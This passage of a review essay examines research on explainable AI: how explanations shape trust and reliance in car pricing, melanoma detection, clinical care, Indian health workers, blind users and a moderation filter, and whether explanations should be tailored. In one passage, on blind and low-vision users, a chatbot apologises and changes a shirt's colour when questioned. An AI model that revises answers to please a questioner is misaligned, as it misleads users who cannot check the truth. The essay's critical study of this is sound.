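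Participants' ratings were a poor guide to the quality of the explanations. In 83 per cent of cases, they said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the traces. Yet the model that wrote the arguments had played no part in producing the answers. When participants called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time and judged it correctly 56 per cent of the time. When they called it unhelpful, those figures were 36 and 67 per cent. However, they gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

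Sources and visible inconsistencies may do more than a justification to help people notice an AI's mistakes. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and others on general-knowledge questions, in which a language model's explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources, which they could check, or when the explanations contained inconsistencies, which hinted that the answers needed checking.

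### Trust, responsibility and used cars

In the car-price experiment, Matschak and colleagues investigated why explanations might lead people to follow wrong advice. In March 2025, they asked 200 participants to decide whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. After deciding, participants saw a small prediction model's advice and could change their answer. The explanations were SHAP feature attributions. The model was normally right 98 per cent of the time, so the researchers altered some of its input data until it was right only half the time. Participants received no feedback on their performance.

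On average, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice in 1.0 of the 12 cases and corrected a wrong answer after right advice in only 0.6, so they would have done slightly better without the AI.

Matschak and colleagues then estimated a chain of links between what participants saw, thought and did. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent thought it more competent and also assigned it more of the responsibility for the decision, and both of these beliefs went with following more wrong advice. Once the analysis held the two beliefs constant, however, people who found the AI more transparent followed *less* wrong advice. The links had these strengths (on a scale where 0 means no link):

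| Link with following wrong advice | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Transparency, with both beliefs held constant | −0.26 |
| Belief that the AI is competent | 0.27 |
| Belief that the AI is responsible | 0.33 |
| Transparency, all routes together | 0.17 |

The two beliefs were not significantly linked to accepting correct advice. The part about responsibility is plausible. A loan officer who reads the model's reasons may feel that the model has made the decision, and so check the file less carefully.

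But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not people's impressions of them. The explanations correlated at 0.105 with following wrong advice and at 0.039 with accepting right advice, and in a sample of 200 any correlation below about 0.14 could be chance. If the estimated chain is correct, explanations have only a tiny effect on following wrong advice through perceived transparency, about 0.03 (0.19 × 0.17). The protective link also depends on adjusting for perceived competence. Before that adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent followed slightly more wrong advice, and it is hard to separate the effects of perceived competence and perceived transparency when the two are so closely correlated. The experiment therefore offers a reasonable account of how over-reliance could arise, but it does not show that the explanations caused any.

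### Telling people about a model's limits

If explanations mostly present a model at its best, one remedy is to tell people where it fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this in October 2025 with 418 people across the United Kingdom. They used an image classifier that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. For each of 15 photographs of skin lesions, participants saw a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was and a heat map of the areas that had most influenced it, then rated their trust in the prediction from 0 to 100.

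Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, but each group received a different introduction to the system. One group saw no examples. Others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same. Ventura and colleagues compared people's trust with six benchmarks of the model's performance, most of them calculated from the cases each participant had seen.

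The introductions made little difference. Examples of good and bad predictions had the same effect on trust. The group that learned about the model's limits differed significantly from the group without examples in how well their case-by-case trust matched performance, but only on three of the six benchmarks, and the differences were inconsistent. The introductions had no reliable effect on scores from a 30-item trust questionnaire once the researchers controlled for existing differences between the groups, such as their general trust in AI.

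Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they had read. Participants saw one of five sets of photographs, and the set explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case trust was, whereas the introduction added about 3 per cent. Much of the set's effect probably comes from how calibration is calculated. If everyone rated their trust at 70 regardless of the case, and the model was right on 60 per cent of one set and 80 per cent of another, trust would be 10 points too high in the first set and 10 points too low in the second. The set would then explain all of the variation in calibration, even though the photographs had not affected anyone's trust. The trust ratings themselves avoid this problem. The set explained 6.4 per cent of their variation and the introduction a further 5.4 per cent, so both effects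 were small and about equal.

The researchers also did not find that calibration improved over the 15 cases, though they could not reliably estimate how it changed over time. Participants had little to learn from because they never found out which lesions were cancerous. A loan officer who finds out years later which borrowers defaulted has somewhat more to learn from.

### Clinicians

Most of these participants were members of the public working on unfamiliar tasks, whereas doctors have more knowledge to help them judge an explanation. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) looked for studies that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust, and found only ten by March 2023. Five reported that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that trust could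 go up or down depending on the explanation.

The evidence is less clear than this count suggests. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. One of the five positive studies did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. Another, of 295 physicians in Taiwan, linked two opinions, finding that physicians were more willing to trust an AI if they thought its results were explainable. One of the three studies that found no effect involved just two physicians and mainly developed a way of measuring trust.

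An explanation can improve decisions without making people more confident in them. In a study of 223 physicians reading chest X-rays, marks on the image that explained the advice had no significant effect on the physicians' confidence in their final diagnoses, but those who were not radiologists made more accurate diagnoses with the marks. By contrast, in a study of 41 practitioners prescribing chemotherapy, the practitioners accepted recommendations more readily when they came with explanations but were no better at spotting the wrong ones.

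An earlier interview study by the same team suggests two reasons. Some clinicians skipped the explanations because they were too long, slowed the work or repeated what the clinician already knew. Others misread them or searched them for support for what they had already decided. Participants suggested designs to interrupt these habits, such as a prompt to confirm a decision before it took effect.

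Newer reviews draw on more studies. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) covers 33 assessments of clinicians' trust or confidence. Twenty-four found an increase, seven mixed effects, one no effect, and one a decrease because the explanations highlighted the wrong parts of the image. The review also reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. The performance result looks much more favourable than Haag's average, but many of the studies compared clinicians before and after they received help from an AI. In one, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent with AI advice that included heat maps. Such a comparison cannot separate the effect of the heat maps from that of the advice.

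Some evidence suggests that explanations move clinicians' trust in the right direction. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reports that explanations often increased trust in very accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. However, clinicians often could not tell which individual recommendations were wrong, and explanations occasionally made them accept more bad advice. Wrong advice substantially lowered their performance.

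### Whether trust in medical AI needs explanation

Even if explanations do not reliably raise trust, it could still be unreasonable to trust a medical AI without one. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether such systems must be explainable, and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Alex London lead the opposing camps. Floridi wants to add explicability to the four usual principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice). London argues that accuracy should come first, because a less accurate test leads to avoidable illness and death.

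Medicine depends on trust. Patients who do not trust their care may stay away or withhold information that the doctor and the AI need. Supporters of AI explanations argue that nobody can reasonably entrust their health to a decision whose basis is unknown. A doctor who does not understand the AI's reasons cannot explain them to the patient.

London's side rejects the second step. Doctors prescribe lithium and paracetamol without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they work. Blackman and Veerapen add that many patients receive a diagnosis that has no known cause or that the doctor reached by ruling out everything else. No reasonable patient withdraws their trust for that reason. On this view, clinicians need good evidence that a system is accurate and reliable, and patients can trust it because their clinicians do. Jacovi and colleagues call this extrinsic trust. Blackman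 and Veerapen also cite evidence that the public trusts accurate medical AI more than understandable medical AI.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a drug that works in a trial will usually work in other hospitals, but a model may not. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, then could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen respond that developers should disclose how they trained and tested a system, so that clinicians can compare their own patients with those in the data. This seems right for the Thai case, since listing the pixels that influenced each result would not have solved the lighting problem.

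That argument is less convincing for another well-known case. A model that predicted the severity of pneumonia treated asthma as protective, because hospitals had given patients with asthma intensive care and they had done well. The model fitted the records, so a test on similar records would not have revealed the problem. But a hospital that used it to decide who could go home might have sent away some of its most vulnerable patients. London replies that the model correctly predicted the outcomes of standard care, and that data on each patient's treatment would have corrected it. That is true, but someone must first notice that the data are missing, and looking at how the model weighs asthma is a good way to do so. This supports giving a global explanation to the people who build and approve the model, but it does not show that each doctor or patient needs an explanation of each result.

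Supporters of explanation also doubt that patients' trust in a doctor carries over to the doctor's software. A patient may trust a doctor in general but not when the doctor hands part of the judgement to an AI. Blackman and Veerapen partly agree and think patients should not leave the question entirely to their doctors.

The hardest problem for the accuracy side arises when the doctor and the model disagree. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, the model is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 26 patients in every 100, and the model will be right about 18 of them. A doctor who knows only these figures should always defer to the model, and so adds nothing to the decision. To do better, the doctor must recognise some of the other eight patients, for whom the model is wrong. An explanation might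 help, but so might the results of an examination that the model never saw.

Blackman and Veerapen conclude that opaque systems are acceptable if a clinician makes the decision and treats the output as one piece of evidence among many, but not if the system decides alone. This relies on the clinician to catch the system's errors. Yet they also cite research in which clinicians struggled to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones, and use it to argue that explanations do not enable clinicians to correct an AI's errors. That research is just as much a reason to doubt that clinicians will correct those errors without explanations.

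Their argument about performance is weaker still. They reason that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model cannot be better than the best model overall. This is correct but does not show that explainability reduces performance, because the best model might be explainable. The argument also does not apply to methods such as SHAP, which explain a finished model without changing its predictions.

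*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026), a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends that developers go beyond a single accuracy figure by reporting performance separately for relevant groups of patients, looking for gaps and saying where predictions are less reliable. It describes better outcomes in real use as the most convincing basis for trust. Reporting by group solves part of the problem of disagreement, because a doctor who knows that a model does poorly on patients over 75 has a reason to overrule it for some patients and not others. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) warns that an explanation can be persuasive without providing much evidence that the prediction is dependable, a danger that reporting by group also avoids. Doctors would still have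 to remember the model's weaknesses and act on them, and the skin-cancer experiment gives little reason to think that a warning at the start will be enough.

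## How explanation needs differ by role, expertise and culture

A doctor may need only a warning that a transplant model does poorly on patients over 75. The engineer who maintains the model needs to know the cause, which might be that few patients in the training data were that old. The patient may want to know whether the doctor took the weakness into account, and a regulator has to decide whether hospitals should use the model for that age group at all.

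Cases like this make the first premise of the argument for tailoring, that recipients need different things from an explanation, look plausible. For a medical AI system, the differences might be as follows:

| Recipient | What they have to do | What would help | How to test whether it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find and fix faults | A global explanation of what the model weighs | Can they find a fault that someone planted? |
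| Clinician | Decide about one patient, often within minutes | Reasons for this output, next to the patient's history | Do they reject wrong outputs and accept right ones? |
| Patient | Agree to treatment, refuse it or ask for a second opinion | What the system is for, its risks, and who makes the decision | Can they say what part the AI played and what they can do about it? |
| Regulator | Approve, restrict or withdraw the system | Error rates for different groups, and the origin of the data | Can they tell a safe system from an unsafe one? |

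These entries are based on reasoning about the tasks. Medical researchers have asked people, usually clinicians, what they find helpful more often than they have tested whether an explanation lets them do their job.

### Developers and clinicians

*Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) followed the design of a warning system at University Hospital Zurich from October 2020 to December 2021. For patients with bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm, the system estimated the risk of losing the blood supply to part of the brain over the next 48 hours. The screen showed the overall risk, a bar chart of how much each fact known at admission had contributed to it, and a heat map of how the contributions of blood results changed over time. The contributions were Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP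 calculates.

The developers wanted clinicians to understand what the model was doing, but the clinicians wanted to know whether its results made sense for the patient. One senior physician found the bar chart reasonable but had no use for the heat map ("I am not a mathematician"). The physician wanted to know what the staff had done on the day the risk peaked, whether the patient had actually lost blood supply, and whether a drug that lowers pressure in the skull would have reduced the risk.

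The two groups also disagreed about what to treat as the truth. Developers relied on the data, because the model had selected the facts that predicted best, while clinicians gave more weight to the patient in front of them. One physician pointed out that the system could not examine anybody, so it would not detect that a patient could no longer move an arm.

Finally, developers hoped the model would find patterns nobody knew about, but clinicians said they would trust it only if it relied on established medical knowledge. A junior physician doubted the model when a high white blood cell count raised its risk estimate, because the physician knew of no such link and thought it might be a coincidence. Another physician had similar doubts about a different blood result, but added that if the machine was right, they would have discovered a new warning sign.

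Bienefeld and colleagues reach their total of 112 participants by adding 95 survey responses, 6 people in a focus group and 11 interviews. Only four developers took part, and none of them answered the survey, so the comparison depends on a handful of conversations with the team behind one system. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) cites the study as evidence of a "fundamental misalignment" between explanation methods and clinical reasoning, which is a broad conclusion to draw from a single intensive care unit.

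*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2024), which combines the results of many interview studies, reports that explanations seem especially crucial when the AI disagrees with the clinician. Some clinicians also remarked that nobody asks them to explain their own diagnoses. A doctor who already agrees with an output may need no explanation, so the need for one can vary as much between a doctor's patients as between professions.

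Clinicians may not ask for the explanations that would help them most. If they accept only results that fit what they already believe, the system can confirm their judgement but rarely improve it. Bienefeld and colleagues recognise this danger and mention confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for one's existing opinion.

### What heart specialists preferred

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. They used a prototype that predicts from seven blood measurements whether a patient's heart failure is about to get suddenly worse. Everybody saw the same patient with three explanations: a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals, and a rule produced by a method called Anchors. An Anchors rule states conditions that are enough to produce the prediction. This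 one gave thresholds for two blood values and put the patient's risk between 67 and 100 per cent.

Twelve of the 15 ranked the bar chart first, two chose the rule and one chose the counterfactuals. In the Zurich study, by contrast, clinicians found Shapley values unhelpful, but the physician there had objected to the heat map, not the bars. Intensive care staff also had less time. A bar chart of seven blood values takes seconds to read once someone has explained the labels, as the interviewers did.

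Participants' preference for the bar chart does not show that it leads to better decisions. The chart's top-ranked factor was a blood marker that cardiologists already use to detect heart failure, and ten participants said the chart matched their own view of the case, which may be part of why they liked it. Participants saw only one patient and no wrong predictions, so the study could not test whether the chart would help them catch a mistake.

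The counterfactuals stated how the predicted risk would fall if certain blood values changed. One cardiologist warned that this might prompt somebody to give a transfusion to raise a patient's haemoglobin, which would be the wrong treatment, and noted that one of the suggested sodium levels would kill the patient. Bienefeld and colleagues similarly worried that changing a blood value might lower the risk score without lowering the actual risk, because their model had learned only which facts tend to occur together.

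Nadia, the refused loan applicant, does not face this problem. If paying off debt lowers the model's estimate enough, the bank will approve her loan, because the bank's decision depends on the model in a way that a patient's heart does not. So a counterfactual can be good advice for someone who wants to change a model's decision but bad advice for someone who wants to change the outcome it predicts. This supports the first premise better than a difference in preferences does, because the same form of explanation helps one recipient and could mislead the other into causing harm.

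Haas and colleagues also found differences within the group. Eight participants wanted explanations combined, for example a bar chart with the counterfactuals one click away. Ten thought the two-value rule too simple, but one suggested it for letters to general practitioners, and another would have liked it for fields outside cardiology. These were specialists' guesses about what non-specialists need, and the study included no general practitioners to confirm them.

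### Agreement on wanting explanations

Different professions can give much more similar answers in a survey. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* (Mihut, Pantea and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 287 people in Romania between April 2025 and April 2026. About half were dental professionals and a quarter were lawyers. The rest were forensic physicians, who investigate the causes of injuries and deaths, and a mixed group of health administrators and patient representatives.

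On a scale from 1 to 10, the respondents gave a median rating of 10 for how important it was that AI explain its decisions clearly, and 84 per cent gave a rating of 8 or more. Nearly 88 per cent said they would not trust a recommendation if they could not verify the reasoning behind it. Mihut and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on either question after correcting for the number of comparisons.

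Part of this agreement comes from the scale, because when at least half the respondents choose the highest possible answer, one group has little room to score above another. The survey also included only 21 forensic physicians, so it could easily have missed a real difference between them and the others.

Even if the groups agreed completely, they might want different explanations, because the question was about how much explanations matter, not what they should contain. Nadia, the loan officer, the data scientist and the regulator could all answer 10 and each have a different explanation in mind. Even if they all wanted a "clear" explanation, a table of SHAP values that is clear to the data scientist may mean nothing to Nadia.

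Other answers in the Romanian survey suggest why the professions might want different information. About 46 per cent of lawyers thought a healthcare institution should bear responsibility for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, compared with 20 per cent of dental professionals. A lawyer who may have to argue that a clinic was at fault needs a record of which system it bought, how it tested the system and who saw the warning, while a dentist choosing a treatment has little use for that record. The question closest to asking what explanations should contain was about tracing AI decisions. In response, 78 per cent wanted clarity about whether the developer or the clinician was responsible, and 67 per cent wanted documentation of where the training data came from. The groups' answers about data sources differed, but not significantly after correction.

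It is less clear that patients and doctors need different things. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) reports that both want to understand how useful an AI system is and what its risks and benefits are, and recommends telling doctors about its data, performance and uncertainties. Many patients might want a shorter version of the same information. Patients and researchers probably differ more. *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of devices that read or stimulate the brain and adjust themselves. Only 14 used explanation methods, mostly to rank measurements by how much they influenced a model. A researcher can use such a ranking to look for the brain signals behind a disease, but a patient with an implant may care more about what it will do next and how to turn it off.

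Regulators, unlike the other groups, need evidence about the explanation itself. If a manufacturer claims that doctors can detect errors by reading a bar chart, the regulator has to judge whether that is true. Haas and colleagues point out that European rules require a manufacturer to demonstrate transparency before a medical AI system is approved, but testing the system in live practice generally requires approval first. The regulator may therefore have to decide based on interviews about a prototype, such as those in their study.

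### Novices and experts

Studies of AI explanations reflect assumptions about what different users want. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-Centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 user studies published up to 2023 and sets out separate design goals for AI novices, who have little or no experience with machine learning, and data experts, who use it for analysis, research or decisions.

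| Group | Goals |
|---|---|
| AI novices | Responsible use, acceptance of the system, a good user experience |
| Data experts | Collaboration between person and AI, better performance by both |

Mangold and colleagues took these goals from the studies' research questions, not from what users said they wanted, and they acknowledge that developers may test things that matter less to users. Acceptance is an example, since a bank wants applicants to accept its model, while Nadia wants a loan or a good reason for being refused.

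Under this division, doctors also count as AI novices unless they work with machine learning. The scheme therefore emphasises acceptance for doctors and performance for data analysts, even though patients depend on their doctors' decisions being right. Of the 65 studies, 56 tested only novices, four tested only data experts and five tested both. None tested the people who design the algorithms.

Reviewers often say that experts want detail and novices want simplicity. Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025) say this in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, a review of 79 studies, 17 of which included both technical and non-technical users. They add that experts look harder for inaccuracies and that technical explanations may confuse novices or make them suspicious. The distinction between experts and novices seems reasonable, but it is mostly about what people like. Even then, lay users may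 not like simplicity, since a 2019 review by Mueller and others reported that people tend to prefer complex explanations when they can compare them with simple ones.

An "expert" can also be an expert in medicine, such as a cardiologist, or in AI, such as a data scientist, and may know nothing about the other field. Eight of the 15 people Haas and colleagues interviewed had never used AI at work, but ten of the 15 rejected the simplest explanation as too simple. They wanted more medical detail, such as the normal range for each blood value and how the values had changed. Giving them less information because they were new to AI would have made the explanation worse, so designers cannot choose the level of detail from a single measure of expertise.

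To learn whether the two groups need different explanations, researchers would have to give both groups the same ones and measure their decisions. The study of 223 physicians reading chest X-rays comes close to this design. Marks on the image helped physicians who were not radiologists, but radiologists would need a different screen only if the marks made their decisions worse. A similar experiment could give cardiologists and general practitioners both the bar chart and the two-value rule, with some wrong predictions mixed in, to show whether the rule suits general practitioners or whether specialists underestimate them.

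### Culture

Most of what researchers know about AI explanations comes from people in a few rich countries. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) examined 206 user studies published from 2012 to July 2022. Nearly half did not report which country or region their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 81 per cent sampled only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, which have about 12 per cent of the world's population. Another 10 per cent had mixed samples, and 8 per cent sampled only people from elsewhere.

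Many of these studies nevertheless drew conclusions about "users" or "people" in general. Of the 75 that did so and gave participants' location, 63 had purely Western samples. In about 94 per cent of all 206 studies, the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect how people respond to explanations. Peters and Carman excluded papers not in English, so they may have missed some research with non-Western participants.

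Peters and Carman think a narrow sample could mislead because people elsewhere might respond differently to explanations. Psychologists have found that people in the United States tend to explain behaviour by a person's character or beliefs, while people in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often cite social roles, norms or circumstances. The first group might say that a man robbed a bank because he was greedy, and the second that he did it because he had lost his job. Most AI explanations cite factors inside the model, which would suit the first group better. In one of Peters and Carman's examples, a learning app tells users that it "thinks" an exercise matches their level. Their alternative is to say that the exercise suited most other users at that level.

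None of the 206 studies compared how people respond to the two kinds of wording, so this remains a hypothesis. People may explain software differently from how they explain a robbery. Peters and Carman also warn against stereotyping, because people within one country differ widely. Even if the hypothesis is correct, tailoring may be unnecessary, because with one extra sentence Nadia's letter could say both that her debts raised the model's estimate and that the bank refuses everyone above 20 per cent.

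Studies in poorer countries were especially rare. According to Peters and Carman, *Making AI Explainable in the Global South* (Okolo, Dell and Vashistha, 2022) found only three papers on explainable AI that involved people there. For *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 35 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, India. All were women, they had done the job for 14 years on average, and 28 had no more than a high-school education.

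Each woman used a tablet to photograph a baby doll that the researchers had coloured yellow. A mock-up app then gave a diagnosis of jaundice, which the researchers had chosen in advance. It explained the diagnosis with pictures based on SHAP and LIME, another popular feature attribution method. The pictures highlighted the areas of the body that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The researchers translated the text into Hindi. They also removed the red that both methods normally use, because staff at a local health organisation warned that red means danger in public health messages.

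All the women struggled with the explanations. They thought the highlighted areas were the parts of the baby that had jaundice. When the interviewer asked one woman why a foot was not yellow, she said the foot had less jaundice. But jaundice affects the whole body, as the women knew when they were not looking at the pictures. The normal-looking foot was a reason to diagnose moderate rather than severe jaundice. Some women also thought that three SHAP pictures, each for a different possible diagnosis, showed one baby getting sicker.

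Several of the women compared the app to a thermometer, and one said that "a machine can never be wrong". When an explanation contradicted what they knew about jaundice, they doubted themselves. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) notes that Okolo and others had also found, before large language models became widespread, that Indian health workers often treated AI as infallible. The women still wanted explanations, hoping to learn from them and to convince families that the diagnosis was not arbitrary.

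Okolo and colleagues had no comparison group, so the study cannot show whether culture, education, unfamiliarity with AI or the pictures caused the confusion. The pictures may have, because six of the 15 heart specialists in Germany made almost the same mistake when they read their table of three counterfactuals as a series of measurements over time. If cardiologists and health workers with a few weeks of medical training both see a sequence where the designer meant separate possibilities, the designer should label the possibilities better for everyone. Calling the problem cultural could lead a company to make a separate Indian version and leave the fault in the original.

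### Disability, age and language

Blind people clearly need different explanations from sighted people, because they cannot see a heat map. Of the 79 studies that Peixoto and colleagues reviewed, only one included participants who reported a visual impairment, and it gave few details about them. Three studies discussed colour blindness. The most common explanation methods were SHAP (33 studies) and LIME (30), which software usually presents as charts.

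Reading the chart aloud would solve only part of the problem for blind users. Many use AI to describe their surroundings, and *The Perceptual Gap* (2026) examines how users can contest an AI's mistake about something they cannot perceive. For *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), Sakib, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six Americans who use screen readers and generative AI. When an AI misidentified an object, these users often blamed their own photography. They checked its answers by scanning a barcode first or taking several pictures from different angles. For money or documents, one of them would call a human volunteer.

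Most of them preferred explanations in the form of a conversation. One described asking an AI whether a shirt was really red, and it apologised and said the shirt was maroon. Sakib and colleagues present such exchanges as a way to challenge the AI. But a chatbot that changes its answer whenever someone questions it would have given the same reply, and the user could not see which colour was right. A note that the photograph was too dark to judge colours would be more useful, and would tell the user whether the problem lay with the picture or the AI. Six interviews can reveal such problems but can't show how common they are.

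*A Survey of Accessible Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) also concentrates on blindness and low vision, and calls for research on other disabilities. Different disabilities can require different designs, since someone with dyslexia might do better with a chart than with the text a blind person needs.

The reviews give even less information about how often researchers include children, older people or people who read an explanation in their second language. Peters and Carman counted countries, and the other reviewers counted types of expertise and disability. A good translation is not always enough. The red in the jaundice pictures would have misled the Indian health workers in any language, and one German cardiologist had to ask what a SHAP value was. EU data protection law already requires especially plain language for children, so a company that serves them should test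 its explanations on children instead of just shortening the adult version.

### When needs conflict

Many apparent conflicts are only about what to put on a screen. The Zurich developers could have kept their heat map on a separate page without taking up any of the physicians' time. The heart specialists' proposal to show a bar chart first and more detail on request would work the same way, and designers can add a text description for blind users without removing the chart. The versions do need to agree, though. If a doctor's screen gives kidney function as the main reason for a warning and the patient's leaflet gives age, the doctor and patient will have trouble discussing the warning.

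Sometimes one group wants information that another would rather withhold. One Indian health worker thought that explaining too much would make villagers panic. Others hoped the app would raise their standing in the community, and admitting that it is sometimes wrong might not help with that. In the Austrian credit case, the EU court left it to an authority or a court to settle such a conflict.

Where nobody has that job, designers should give most weight to the people who would suffer from a wrong decision and have no other way to learn about it. A developer can run the model again and a regulator can demand documents, but a patient may know only what the clinic chooses to say. The patient's explanation can sometimes come later, though. In an emergency, the patient is better off if the doctor gets a quick answer and explains it afterwards.

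The hardest conflicts are about how the system should behave. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that a system should support both exploration and the quick confirmation that clinicians need in urgent cases, and that clinicians should learn to switch between the two. This is sensible for a new warning sign that researchers can investigate later, but less helpful when waiting for confirmation means losing time. Bienefeld and colleagues describe an early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had to delay its alerts until symptoms appeared because clinicians did not trust earlier ones. The delay made the alerts credible to clinicians but meant that patients lost the early warning.

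A record of what happened after past alerts might have changed the clinicians' minds. A better explanation of the model's reasoning might not have, since the early alerts by definition came before anything they could see. The physician in Zurich wanted to know whether the patient had developed the condition after the risk score rose, and a hospital could answer that question for every alert. If 60 of the last 100 early alerts had been followed by confirmed sepsis, clinicians would have good reason to examine the next patient at once.

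## Whether personal traits change how explanations work

Two loan officers with the same job and training can still differ in age, personality and how much they enjoy hard thinking. The second premise of the argument for tailoring is that such differences change how a given explanation affects a person. Several research groups have measured people's traits in experiments without tailoring the explanations. Their results seem to conflict, but some of the experiments could not have tested the premise.

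### Predicting an outcome and changing an effect

A trait *predicts* an outcome if people who have more of it tend to score higher or lower. It *moderates* the effect of an explanation if the explanation makes more difference to some people than to others. Suppose the bank gives every refused applicant an explanation and then tests how well they understand the decision. Applicants under 40 average 8 out of 10, and older ones average 6. Here are three invented sets of scores that all fit this result:

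| Pattern | Younger, no explanation | Younger, explanation | Older, no explanation | Older, explanation | Gain, younger | Gain, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age only predicts | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 | +2 | +2 |
| Older people gain more | 7 | 8 | 2 | 6 | +1 | +4 |
| Older people lose | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | +3 | −1 |

The bank has seen only the scores of 8 and 6, so it cannot tell which row applies. Age moderates the explanation's effect in the second and third rows, but the bank has a reason to stop giving older applicants this explanation only in the third. In the second row, older applicants understand less than younger ones but gain more from the explanation, so giving them a less detailed one because of their low scores would be a mistake.

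The bank could also miss moderation. If both groups averaged 7 with the explanation, age would predict nothing, even if the explanation had raised one group's average from 4 and lowered the other's from 9.

### Age, personality and a comment filter

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, recruited 149 people online, aged 18 to 67, to act as moderators for a social media company. Detoxify, a language classifier, had labelled 100 Wikipedia discussion comments as toxic or non-toxic, and participants checked as many as they could in 20 minutes. Each comment appeared with the ten words that had counted most highlighted and a bar chart of their weights, calculated with LIME. In one complaint about political correctness, the word "bastard" had a weight of 0.829 and the next word only 0.030. Participants could correct the label, change the weights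 or add words of their own.

Beforehand, participants reported their experience with AI and filled in a ten-item questionnaire on the five personality traits that psychologists use most: openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards unstable emotions). Afterwards they completed an eight-item trust scale and rated their own understanding from 1 to 5. They also answered 12 questions, marked out of 15, that tested their actual understanding of how the system worked.

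Only age and openness significantly predicted actual understanding. With the other traits held constant, someone ten years older scored about half a mark lower, as did someone one point higher on the seven-point openness scale. Age and the five personality traits together explained about 11 per cent of the variation in understanding. No model significantly predicted trust or how actively people engaged with the system. Gender and experience with AI predicted nothing, although experience hardly varied, with almost everybody scoring between 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10.

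The finding about openness is odd, since one would expect curious people to understand a new system better. Nimmo and colleagues suspect a measurement error, because the short questionnaire is known to measure openness poorly.

Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and that designers should concentrate on larger groups such as data scientists and regulators. The experiment supports this less than it seems to. Everyone saw the same kind of explanation and nobody went without, so the results can't show whether personal traits change an explanation's effect. Older participants might have understood the classifier less well with any explanation, or with none. The study found no link between personality and trust, but explanations could still raise some people's trust and lower others'.

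The sample was also too small to rule out modest links. The researchers calculated that it could reliably detect an effect size of 0.15, which in this kind of analysis means that the traits together explain about 13 per cent of the variation.

Their practical objections to personalisation are more persuasive. They suspect that researchers study age, gender and personality largely because recruitment platforms supply the data or a short questionnaire can collect them. Users would have to fill it in before getting any benefit, which is hardly worthwhile for a system they will use once, as Nadia used the bank's. Even if older people do understand less, nobody yet knows which design would help them.

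Participants in the experiment also judged their own understanding poorly. Their perceived understanding of the system correlated at only 0.014 with their actual understanding, so a bank that chose each applicant's explanation by asking "Was this clear?" couldn't be sure that applicants understood any more than before. Trust correlated at 0.204 with perceived understanding and at 0.029 with actual understanding, but even 0.204 is weak, and the difference could be due to chance.

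### Students who could ask why

In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2021) compared two groups of university students who were learning an algorithm with a tutoring program. The program tracks how each student works and gives a hint when it predicts that the student is learning poorly. One group could click on a hint to find out why they had received it, and could then view as many as six pages of text and diagrams about the program's rules, their own scores under those rules and the ranking of possible hints. The other group got the hints alone.

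Of the 72 students, 25 never received a hint, and another six could have opened an explanation but never did. That left 24 who read explanations and 17 in the comparison group. The two groups learned about equally. Between a test before the session and one after it, students who read explanations gained 49 per cent of the marks they could have gained, and the comparison group gained 45 per cent. Students who read explanations trusted the hints more and found them more helpful.

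The researchers had measured eleven traits, including the five personality traits, need for cognition, curiosity and reading proficiency. Three of them made a significant difference:

| Trait | Result |
|---|---|
| Need for cognition | High scorers spent longer looking at the explanations |
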